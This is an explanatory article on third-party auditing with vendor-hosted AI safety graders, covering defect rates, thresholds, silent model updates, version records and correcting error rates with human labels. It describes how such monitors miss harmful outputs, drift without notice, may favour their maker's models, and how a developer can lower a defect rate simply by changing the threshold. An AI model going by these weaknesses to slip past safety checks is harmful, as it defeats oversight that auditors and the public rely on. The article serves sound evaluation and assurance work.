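# Relying on safety graders hosted by AI vendors in third-party assurance

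## What a vendor-hosted safety grader does and who relies on it

A safety grader is a model that reads another AI system's output and labels it safe or unsafe, or scores how harmful it is. Developers run graders over thousands of answers before they release a chatbot, and many published safety figures are counts of the answers a grader flagged. Product documentation also calls graders "evaluators", "judges" or "classifiers".

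A vendor-hosted grader runs on the servers of the company that supplies it. The customer sends text and gets a verdict back, usually without seeing the model that produced it. This matters most in third-party assurance, where someone other than the developer judges a system's safety and others rely on that judgment. An auditor who uses a vendor-hosted grader doesn't own it, and the vendor can change it between audits.

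### One test from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a retailer's customer-service chatbot produces violent content. (The retailer and the numbers in this example are invented.) The auditor assembles 1,000 prompts, some ordinary customer questions and some attempts to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft lets customers use their own test data or generate prompts with simulators, which can imitate attacks. The auditor's software sends each prompt to the chatbot and stores the answer.

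The software then sends each prompt and its answer to the grader. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the violence grader returns a severity score from 0 to 7, a pass or fail label, and a short reason. In the sample result on Microsoft's reference page, the score is 0 and the reason is that the response refuses to provide harmful content. The label is pass if the score is at or below a threshold, which is 3 by default, and fail if it is higher.

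The defect rate is the share of tested outputs that the grader marks as unsafe. For these risks, Microsoft defines it as the percentage of the test set that scores above the threshold. If 24 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers score 4 or more, the defect rate is 2.4%.

That defect rate describes only the auditor's 1,000 prompts. If half of them were attacks, we can infer little from it about how many real customers would see something violent. The rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose another 61 answers scored 2 or 3. They pass under the default, but the sample code in Microsoft's *Evaluating content safety in your .NET AI applications* (2025) accepts only violence scores below 2. Under that rule, 85 answers fail and the defect rate is 8.5%, with the same chatbot and grader.

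### Microsoft Foundry's safety graders

Microsoft calls these graders "risk and safety evaluators". *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) announced their public preview in March 2024. The evaluators for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm use the 0 to 7 scale. Most of the others return only pass or fail. For example, one checks generated code for security holes, and another checks whether the system obeyed hostile instructions hidden in a document it was reading.

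The scale has four bands: very low (0–1), low (2–3), medium (4–5) and high (6–7). The default threshold falls between low and medium, so results depend on how the grader separates those two bands. For violence, Microsoft puts fictional or real-world violence in the low band if it has no graphic detail or glorification. The medium band includes threats, blaming the victims of abuse, and "moderately detailed gore". A scene from a crime novel could fall in either band, and two careful human readers might well disagree about which. A single pass or fail doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold, which is a good reason to keep the scores.

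Microsoft's safety graders run on models that Microsoft hosts. The customer only identifies the Foundry project making the request, and does not choose or deploy the grading model. Microsoft's quality graders, which assess things like fluency, require the customer to supply a model.

As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's transparency note, a document on how the service works and where it falls short, the models were both versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One, fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job), attacks the customer's application to produce a test set, and the other labels the results. An auditor working in December 2026 cannot tell from the documents cited here whether GPT-4o still does the grading. Microsoft's retirement schedule of June 2026 gave 1 October 2026 as the date on which customers would lose the ordinary versions of GPT-4o, and 1 October 2027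 for fine-tuned versions already in use. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-4o from its own service for developers on 14 January 2027. Those dates apply to customers, and Microsoft could keep running an old model inside its own product. The reference page for the graders mentions only "a set of language models".

The arrangement in the note could also create shared blind spots if the same family of models writes the attacks and marks the answers. A kind of harm that GPT-4o tends to miss could be absent from the test and also go unnoticed when it appears in an answer. Microsoft doesn't report this as a problem, but an auditor can guard against it with little effort by adding prompts from another source.

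Coverage is narrower than the graders' names suggest. The reference page defines hateful and unfair content to include attacks on people for their religion, sexual orientation or disability, but the transparency note lists disability, sexuality and religion among the factors that "don't currently have coverage". So a chatbot could pass the hate test without being tested for religious hatred. According to the note, the service is also best suited to English text, and Microsoft's concepts of sexual, violent and self-harm content are less developed than its concept of hate.

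Microsoft suggests that customers share their Foundry project, including its safety results, with "auditors or compliance stakeholders". It also tells them not to rely on the results "in isolation", and asks for human reviewers, including experts in the relevant field, to check whether the testing was thorough. These recommendations are consistent if the auditor treats the shared results as a starting point. The project contains the developer's test, run on prompts the developer chose and graded by Microsoft's model, so it has no evidence independent of both companies unless the auditor adds some.

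### Two other designs

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a simpler product. A developer sends text or an image, and the service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. The score measures the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, whereas Foundry's score measures severity. Mildly but unmistakably violent content could score high on OpenAI's scale and low on Foundry's, so converting one score into the other would be misleading.

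The endpoint is also intended for a different purpose than auditing. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the primary aim as helping developers protect their users and applications. It is a filter for live traffic, whereas an auditor uses it to measure a system's safety. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions. A flagged refusal does little harm in a filter, but in a defect rate it counts as a failure even though the system did the right thing. Images need similar care because several categories cover text only, and for an image sent without text the service returns a score of 0 in those categories without having checked the image for them.

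OpenAI discloses more about this grader than Microsoft does about Foundry's. The information sheet reports accuracy in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a grader can catch most harmful items without flagging many harmless ones. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with only 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. The tests date from September 2024.

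Customers can also specify a version of the endpoint's model. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one snapshot, or fixed version, named omni-moderation-2024-09-26. It also lists an alias, omni-moderation-latest, which OpenAI can point to a different model. The examples in the moderation guide use the alias. In the same guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating. A developer who copies the examples has therefore accepted future changes, perhaps without noticing.

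In the third design, the customer writes a prompt that tells a general chat model how to grade. Microsoft offers this as "Azure OpenAI graders", for customers who want "full control over the prompt". The customer also picks the model, lists the possible labels and decides which of them pass. An auditor can print the whole prompt in an appendix, which is impossible with Foundry's safety graders, but the customer has to show that the prompt works. OpenAI's *Graders* guide recommends testing a grading prompt against grades from human experts and adding difficult cases as they are found.

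In OpenAI's version, the score defaults to 0 when the grader fails to return a number. That is sensible if 0 means "completely wrong", but if 0 means "harmless", a malfunction would count as a clean result.

The customer controls only the prompt, because the vendor still runs the service. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its hosted evaluation tools, including these graders, on 30 November 2026. Customers could take their prompts with them, and OpenAI directed them to Promptfoo, where test definitions are in a file that the customer keeps, according to OpenAI's migration guide.

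### Why people use them, and who depends on the result

All three designs are attractive because they handle large volumes, cost little, and are maintained by someone else. Microsoft accepts up to 100,000 rows in one batch. At a minute per row, a person would take about 42 working weeks to read them, and some of the content would be disturbing. OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation endpoint. Microsoft says that groups of experts regularly audit its testing against human ratings, which few small developers could pay for. For many of them, the realistic alternative is a quick look at a few dozen answers.

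Developers are the first to rely on a grader's verdict. Microsoft built its safety graders to run inside developers' automated tests, where a bad score can block a new version's release, and it recommends them for all applications. Developers of the largest models also use graders in their own safety reports. In an addendum to its GPT-5 report, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to check whether answers broke its policies and reported the rate of answers that were "not unsafe", so anyone who cites that rate is also relying on OpenAI's graders.

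Auditors also rely on these graders. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment can also draw on documents and interviews. A grader's verdicts are part of the evaluation. The auditor signs the assessment, and an auditor who copies a defect rate into the conclusion hasn't made the judgement that the client was paying for.

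Customers and regulators rely on the grader less directly. A company choosing a chatbot may see only the auditor's summary or a ranking. Microsoft, for example, publishes safety leaderboards that compare models by how often attacks on them succeed, as scored by the graders from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Where a law requires outside audits, a regulator may see a report that doesn't mention a grader. These readers are the least likely to notice a grading mistake, and they have no control over the grading.

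| Part | Foundry's safety graders | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Chat model with a grading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Microsoft chooses | OpenAI chooses; the customer can name a snapshot | The customer chooses from the vendor's range |
| Prompt or definitions of harm | Microsoft writes them | OpenAI writes them | The customer writes them |
| Threshold | Default of 3, which the customer can change | OpenAI sets the flags; the customer can set cut-offs on the scores | The customer sets it |
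| Timing of updates | Microsoft decides | OpenAI decides, for anyone who uses the alias | The customer decides, until the vendor retires the model |

"The customer" in this table is whoever ordered the test, often the developer of the system being tested. Microsoft encourages customers to adjust the threshold to suit their field, which is reasonable because a children's tutor and a crime-fiction tool need different limits. But a developer can also lower the defect rate just by changing the threshold, so an auditor should ask for the threshold before looking at the rate.

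### Four reasons a verdict may mislead

A verdict can mislead because the grader is wrong, is inconsistent, or has changed since the last test, or because the vendor has an interest in the answer. These problems need separate checks, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another. People tend to group them all under "reliability".

The simplest case is grader error. Suppose human reviewers read all 1,000 of the invented chatbot's answers and find that 30 are truly unsafe. The grader flagged 24 answers: 18 of those 30 and 6 harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe outputs that it flags, is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Its specificity, the share of truly safe outputs that it passes, is 964 out of 970, or 99.4%. The reported defect rate of 2.4% is close to the true rate of 3.0% only because the 6 false alarms offset half of the 12 unsafe answers that the grader missed.

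A grader's verdicts can also vary at random. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same answer might score 3 on Monday, which passes, and 4 on Tuesday, which fails. Repeatability is how often the same grader gives the same verdict when it receives the same input again. Microsoft attributes false positives and false negatives to the "non-deterministic nature" of language models, but this explains only some of them, since a grader that misses the same threat every time is repeatable and still wrong. Rerunning the test reveals random variation but not these consistent errors, and it does so only if the grader scores the input again. In the set-up that Microsoft's *Tutorial* on response safety describes, the software stores each verdict and reuses it for 14 days by default, so a second run within that time can simply return the first run's verdict.

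A defect rate can change over time for several reasons. Suppose the chatbot's rate is 1.2% six months later. The developer may have improved the chatbot. The vendor may also have changed the grader, its prompt or its settings, so that the same answers now get different verdicts, which is called grader drift. If the vendor makes such a change without disclosing a version and a date, it is a silent update. Or the grader may be unchanged but less accurate because the text reaching it is different, for example because customers have begun writing in Spanish. This is called input shift. The tutorial advises developers to follow overall trends instead of single results, because scores can vary as the product and the models evolve. This is good advice for a developer who doesn't want every small fluctuation to block a release. But an auditor can't assume the trend reflects only the chatbot, because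 it also includes the effects of changes in the grader.

The vendor's commercial interest is the hardest influence to detect in a grader's scores. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its customers can also build on models from OpenAI's rivals, such as Anthropic, and grade the results with the same Foundry graders. A grader may rate its own outputs too favourably (self-preference), or do the same for other models from the same maker (family bias). This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, but the vendor's staff also decide where "medium" begins and which complaints about the grader to fix first, and those decisions can favour the company's own products. High accuracy and repeatability don't rule out such bias. A grader could be right 95% of the time and return the same verdicts on every run, yet make most of its mistakes in favour of one company's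 models. An auditor has to count the errors separately for each maker to detect this.

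## Recording which grader produced the result

To check a grader for error, inconsistency, change or bias, an auditor first needs to know which grader gave the verdicts. A hosted grader's name may refer to different models and settings at different times, unlike the version number of ordinary software, which identifies one fixed program that anyone can install and run again.

### What to write down

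A good record lets another auditor repeat the run, or work out why a repeat gave a different result. It should start with the grader's model identifier, copied exactly as the software sent it, and note whether this is an alias or a snapshot. It should also include the grader's prompt, its policy text (the definitions of harm it applies) and the threshold. If the grader is a language model, the record should include the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature (which controls how much chance affects the choice of words) and the seed (a number that makes the random choices repeatable).

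The record needs to include the region as well as the date. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that vendors can serve different versions under one name to different regions, accounts or groups of users, for example during a gradual rollout.

Raw responses are the full replies, before any software reduces them to a pass or a fail. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model*, about tests from June 2026, shows why they are worth keeping. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and used a program that looked for a tag in each answer to count how often the model complied. The program found 6 cases, but 84 of the answers had no tag because the model had replied in ordinary prose. Eleven graders given the full text put the rate at 12%. The author could correct the undercount because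 the answers were still on file.

Stored answers also let an auditor grade the same material again later. Microsoft requires only the text of the response, not access to the tested model. The record should also include the response metadata, such as the time, the request number and any model name that the server reports.

How much of this an auditor can see depends on the type of grader.

| Item | Foundry's safety graders | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Chat model with a grading prompt |
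|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Model family only, in a separate document | Alias or snapshot | Alias or snapshot |
| Grader prompt | Hidden | Hidden, if there is one | Visible |
| Policy text | Published definitions, not the grader's own guidelines | Published category descriptions | Visible |
| Threshold | Visible | Visible only for cut-offs that the customer sets | Visible |
| Sampling settings | Hidden | Hidden, if there are any | Visible where the customer can set them |
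| Raw response | Score, label and reason | Flags and scores | Full text |

The auditor can always record the date, and usually the region of the customer's account, but may not know where the vendor ran the grader.

Microsoft derived the guidelines for Foundry's grader from the ones it gives to human reviewers, but the two have since diverged, most of all for hate and unfairness. Microsoft also plans regular releases to improve labelling. A saved copy of the public policy definitions therefore proves only what Microsoft told customers on a certain day, not what instructions the grader received.

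### What a model name identifies

An auditor needs a grader's name to be stable, which Ristea and Mavroudis define as leading to the same configuration on every occasion when people will rely on it. The configuration includes the model, its prompts, any classifiers and filters, the sampling settings, and the software and hardware that run it.

On this account, "the grader called X is accurate" combines the claim that some configuration was accurate when the auditor tested it with the claim that people who use the name X later will reach the same configuration. If only the first is true, nobody can use the name to find the grader that passed the test.

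A snapshot is supposed to make the second claim safe. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with system_fingerprint, the most detailed identifier OpenAI supplies, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind a response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, using a single account, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Four of the names were dated snapshots. Each of those four returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no name returned its most common fingerprint in more than 18.8% of responses.

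OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint field covers, and a new value might reflect only a different machine, so the models didn't necessarily change their behaviour 163 times. An auditor can't tell from the fingerprint whether a change is harmless or important. The field was more useful for tracing the gpt-4o alias, which shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This matches OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't return it.

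The LessWrong tests reached Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. The model's behaviour varied widely, although OpenRouter reported the same dated version throughout. Within twelve days, the compliance rate on the same 100 requests was 57% in each of the first two runs, then 35%, 39% and 19%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the fall. OpenRouter may also have changed the route. When the author tested two routes separately, the model complied with about 27% of requests on one and a few percent on the other, although the reported version was the same. Tests of one model through one router can't show how common this is, but the difference is reason enough to record the route as well as the model.

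### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) measured how much vendors disclose about changes like these. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several makers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts only.

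One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the services. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but didn't score the companies independently. Two people scoring separately would have been better, since some questions call for judgement. However, the evidence is public, with a source and a quotation for each score. The researchers also searched for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero, which matters because the most important findings are zeros.

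| What an outsider can find | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can request by name | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 |
| A map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 |
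| A safety report that names the evaluated snapshot | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative than the totals. Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, so the low scores don't come from a lack of safety work. But an outsider can't find a chain of custody, a checkable link between the version named in an evaluation and the version served.

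For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, called a system card, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who use OpenAI's service can request a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The system card doesn't connect these names, so an auditor who uses the snapshot can't tell which of the published results, if any, apply to it.

Anthropic came closest. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that its servers return the requested snapshot, and the same is true of every other company in the sample.

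Changelogs are a weak substitute. Eight companies publish one, but they mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper's text and its tally give different numbers). An auditor who finds no mention of a grader in a changelog therefore has little evidence that the grader stayed the same.

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The same model can still behave differently from one host to another. Azure OpenAI, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. The filter could block a grading prompt before the grader judges it, because the text to be graded is often harmful. If that happens, the auditor should record a missing verdict, never a pass. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs its models. Hosts sometimes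 lower the precision to save money, which can change a model's answers.

### Permission to test

Terms of service can also hinder auditors. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions on benchmarking at six of the nine companies. Cohere's terms explicitly rule out use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

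Six out of nine probably overstates the obstacle for a typical auditor, who isn't building a rival model. Still, companies enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an auditor. Someone who plans to measure a vendor's grader and publish its error rate should get written permission first. Abraham and Bucknall suggest legal protection for testing in the public interest and rules on which updates a vendor must disclose.

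### One name that moved and one that cannot

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the model name deepseek-chat in May 2024. Over the next nineteen months, it used that name for a succession of models, with ten documented releases. Suppose an auditor used deepseek-chat as a grader in June 2024, repeated the test in June 2025, and recorded only the name. The two reports would appear to use the same grader, even though the model had changed.

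DeepSeek disclosed these updates in its public release notes, so if the auditor had also written down the dates, the notes would show which version was in use each time. But the auditor still couldn't use the name to call the 2024 grader in 2025. That rules out the most useful comparison, which is to grade the new answers with the old grader to see whether the chatbot or the grader has changed.

Replicate's system avoids this problem. The company identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the files, so any change to them produces a different string. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so an auditor who records the hash can request the same version a year later.

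According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hash lets an evaluator verify that the served version is identical to the evaluated one. This slightly overstates what the hash can establish, because the auditor can compare two hashes but still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes. Hardware-based proof is meant to close that gap. Even so, Replicate's practice shows that a commercial service can keep fixed versions available.

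The same approach works for safety classifiers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform for guardrails, which are filters that detect and block attacks on language models. Its developers never alter a detector after release. They run each new version alongside the old one, so customers can keep using the detector they have already tested. A vendor could offer graders in the same way, though it would have to run some old ones for longer.

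### A second study of 13 providers

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar conclusion from the documentation of seven model developers and six hosts. Its standard for a full chain of custody required a version name for the evaluated model, a visible identifier for the served model, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

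The paper also reports four small tests of live services. One compared different endpoints for the same model, DeepSeek V3, and another compared languages within a single deployment. A third examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, and the last repeated prompts under deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. Because the results weren't linked to a fixed version, the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to a particular cause.

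The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both rely heavily on public documentation and may well have used some of the same vendor documents. A vendor could have excellent internal records, which an auditor with a contract may be able to obtain. The auditor should ask for the grader's version history before the work begins.

### Why graders are harder to identify

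Both studies concern served models in general, but the argument applies more strongly to graders because a grader's verdict depends on its prompt, policy text and threshold as well as its model, and sometimes on a separate classifier. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the underlying model stays the same.

Suppose Microsoft revised its grader's instructions so that a certain kind of verbal threat scored 3 instead of 4. Under the default threshold, every answer containing such a threat would move from fail to pass, even if the model were still GPT-4o and the public definition of violence had not changed. Readers could not detect the revision from the model name alone.

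The other two designs offer some protection. A customer of OpenAI's moderation endpoint should request the dated snapshot and store the scores as well as the flags, because if OpenAI later moved the cut-off for a flag, the same score would come with a different flag. An auditor using a grading prompt can save its exact text, including the template that inserts the chatbot's answer, and is then uncertain only about the served model and any filters around it.

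An auditor also has to identify both the chatbot and the grader. If the developer can't say which version of the chatbot the auditor tested, the auditor can't explain a change in the defect rate, even with perfect records of the grader.

### Azure's check on fine-tuned models

Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a safety check that leaves almost no audit trail. When a customer fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft checks the training data for harmful content, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. As of November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the test simulates a conversation with the new model and applies Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them. If the model fails, a message names the categories of harm, but the service logs only the final assessment,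 "deployable or not deployable".

The check itself was still in use in April 2026, when Microsoft said in its fine-tuning guide that customers who pause a training job would get a deployable version once the safety evaluations were complete. The rule about logging may have changed since November 2025, so an auditor should confirm it with Microsoft before relying on it.

A log entry that reads "deployable" omits how many conversations Microsoft simulated, how close the model came to the threshold, and which grader scored it. It shows little more than that Microsoft's check allowed the model through on a certain date. A failure is slightly more informative because it comes with categories, but it can also lack detail. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes a training-data failure that read "violence (70)". The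 message was supposed to include samples of the harmful lines, but no line numbers followed.

The service could keep the scores, the thresholds and a grader version without keeping any of the customer's text. Privacy is a reasonable argument for keeping so little now, but it applies mainly to that text. Microsoft doesn't store customers' training data for these evaluations, and few customers would want it to store their unfinished model's worst answers.

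OpenAI runs a similar check, and a thread on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, shows how a sparse record makes a failure hard to explain. After a new model failed, a developer trained another on an older dataset that had passed before, using the same seed and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", but didn't explain what had gone wrong. The grader may have changed. The retrained model may also have differed from the one that had passed, since training with the same seed can occasionally give different results, according to Microsoft's guide. With the scores and grader version from both checks, the developer could have started to distinguish between these explanations.

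### A specimen record

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, ICML 2026) proposes a short "audit card" for decisions about updating a model. The procedure uses a frozen set of tests and a declared policy for the grader, compares the old and new versions item by item, and ends in a decision to release the update, block it or escalate.

The simpler specimen below describes a single run of Foundry's violence grader on the retailer's chatbot. The details of the run are invented, but the entries about what Microsoft discloses are real. The last column separates what the auditor observed from what they had to take on trust. Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving a blank, which could mean that nobody asked.

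| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 09:10 to 10:25 UTC | Auditor's log |
| Tested system | Customer-service chatbot, release 4.2 | Developer's statement |
| Test set | 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers, stored with a hash of each file | Auditor's files |
| Grader | Foundry violence evaluator | Auditor's software |
| Grader model | Not disclosed for this run; Microsoft's note of April 2026 names GPT-4o | Vendor's statement |
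| Alias or snapshot | No snapshot available; the grader may change without a new name | Vendor's documentation |
| Grader prompt | Not disclosed; auditor asked Microsoft for it on 1 December | Auditor's correspondence |
| Policy text | Public definition of violence, saved on 3 December; the grader's own guidelines may differ | Vendor's documentation |
| Threshold | 3, so scores of 4 or more fail | Auditor's settings |
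| Sampling settings | Not disclosed | None |
| Region and route | Project in Sweden Central, called directly | Auditor's settings |
| Reuse of stored verdicts | Switched off | Auditor's settings |
| Raw responses | 1,000 scores, labels and reasons, stored with a hash of the file | Auditor's files |
| Response metadata | Time and request number for each call | Vendor's server |
| Missing verdicts | 4 timeouts, all graded on a second attempt; no items blocked | Auditor's log |
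| Result | 24 answers failed, a defect rate of 2.4%; another 61 scored 2 or 3 | Auditor's calculation from the grader's scores |

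## Measuring the grader's errors against human labels

With a complete record, an auditor knows which grader ran but not how often it was wrong. To find that out, the auditor has people label some of the same answers and compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a grader can flag about the right number of answers but the wrong ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight graders, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, with human labels on 1,040 answers that two of Meta's Llama models gave under an automated attack. People judged 48 of the answers (4.6%) harmful, and the endpoint flagged 58 (5.6%). But the endpoint missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers, a sensitivity of only 27%, and flagged 45 harmless ones.

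The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the human labels recorded whether the attack had succeeded, while the endpoint checks for categories of harmful content. But an auditor who uses the endpoint to count successful attacks is also treating harmful content as a measure of success.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The human-labelled answers should come from the outputs under audit. Public test sets are easier to get, but their writing style may differ from the audited chatbot's, and developers may have trained the grader on them. The sample must also include answers that the grader passed, because any harm it missed will be among those.

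In an invented example, an audit covers 1,000 answers and the grader flags 60 of them. People label all 60 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 940 that passed. They find that 31 of the flagged answers and 2 of the 200 passed answers are unsafe. Two misses in 200 suggest about 9 among all 940, so the grader caught about 31 of 40 unsafe answers, a sensitivity of 77%. Dividing 31 by the 33 unsafe answers that the reviewers found would overstate the sensitivity as 94%, because they labeled every flagged answer but only about a fifth of the others.

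Even the 77% is very uncertain. Finding 2 unsafe answers in 200 is compatible with anything from about 1 to 34 in the full 940, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 48% to 97%. To narrow that range, people have to read many more passed answers, nearly all of them harmless.

A second grader can reduce the number of answers that people need to label. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. An auditor could label every disputed answer and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results for the different sampling rates. The random sample is essential because graders can make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of graders used in training, people labelled answers that the grader had confidently passed and found 10 harmful ones. GPT-4o mini caught none of them,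 and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught only the same one. Ten answers are too few to establish a rate, but this result is a good reason not to replace the human reviewers with a stronger grader.

Reviewers should see the prompt and the answer but not the grader's verdict, and flagged and passed answers should be shuffled together. Otherwise reviewers may lean towards the verdict, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Microsoft's portal has a column where people can give each result a thumbs up or thumbs down. These marks are useful for catching obvious mistakes, but they aren't blind labels, because reviewers see the grader's results when they make them.

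Labelling only the flagged answers saves money, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers the grader missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) uses 6,642 human-verified labels, all for answers that a grader called StrongREJECT had flagged. This choice was reasonable because one of the paper's attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and most attempts fail. Only 1,437 of the labelled answers, or 22%, were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that were right, which can only lower them. In the invented audit, this method would lower the rate from 6% to 3.1% and leave out the 9 or so harmful answers that the grader missed.

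### Correcting the defect rate

In the invented audit, the auditor can add the 31 and the 9 and report a true rate of about 4%. The auditor needs a formula to apply the measured error rates to answers that nobody has labelled, such as next month's batch. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published such a formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

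The grader's flags come from two groups of answers. It flags truly unsafe answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and truly safe ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. Therefore:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

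true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose further labelling gives the grader a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and the grader flags 60 of 1,000 new answers. The true rate of unsafe answers is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9% instead of 6%. As a check, 39 unsafe answers would produce about 31 flags and 961 safe ones about 29, for a total of 60.

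The correction can also raise the unsafe rate. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than 13% of the answers are truly unsafe and too low when more are.

If the grader flagged only 20 of the 1,000 answers, the formula would give −1.3%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.97 should produce about 30 false alarms even if all the answers were harmless. A negative result is a warning that the specificity may be wrong for these answers, or that the grader may have changed since people labelled the sample, though chance might also explain the shortfall.

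The bottom of the fraction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often. When J is small, the correction magnifies any error in the observed rate. J was about 0.23 for OpenAI's endpoint in the Llama test, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would shift the corrected rate by more than four points.

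### How wide the interval becomes

The corrected rate of 3.9% depends on three estimates: the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty in all three:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate among n graded answers, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The labelled sample contains m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe answers. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, with adjustments for small samples. The table applies their method to the invented example.

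| Calculation | Labelled answers | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, as if the grader were perfect | None | 4.7% to 7.7% |
| Corrected, as if the error rates were known exactly | Unlimited | 2.2% to 6.0% |
| Corrected | 50 unsafe, 2,000 safe | 1.9% to 6.5% |
| Corrected | 50 unsafe, 200 safe | 0% to 7.4% |
| Corrected | 500 unsafe, 200 safe | 0% to 7.2% |

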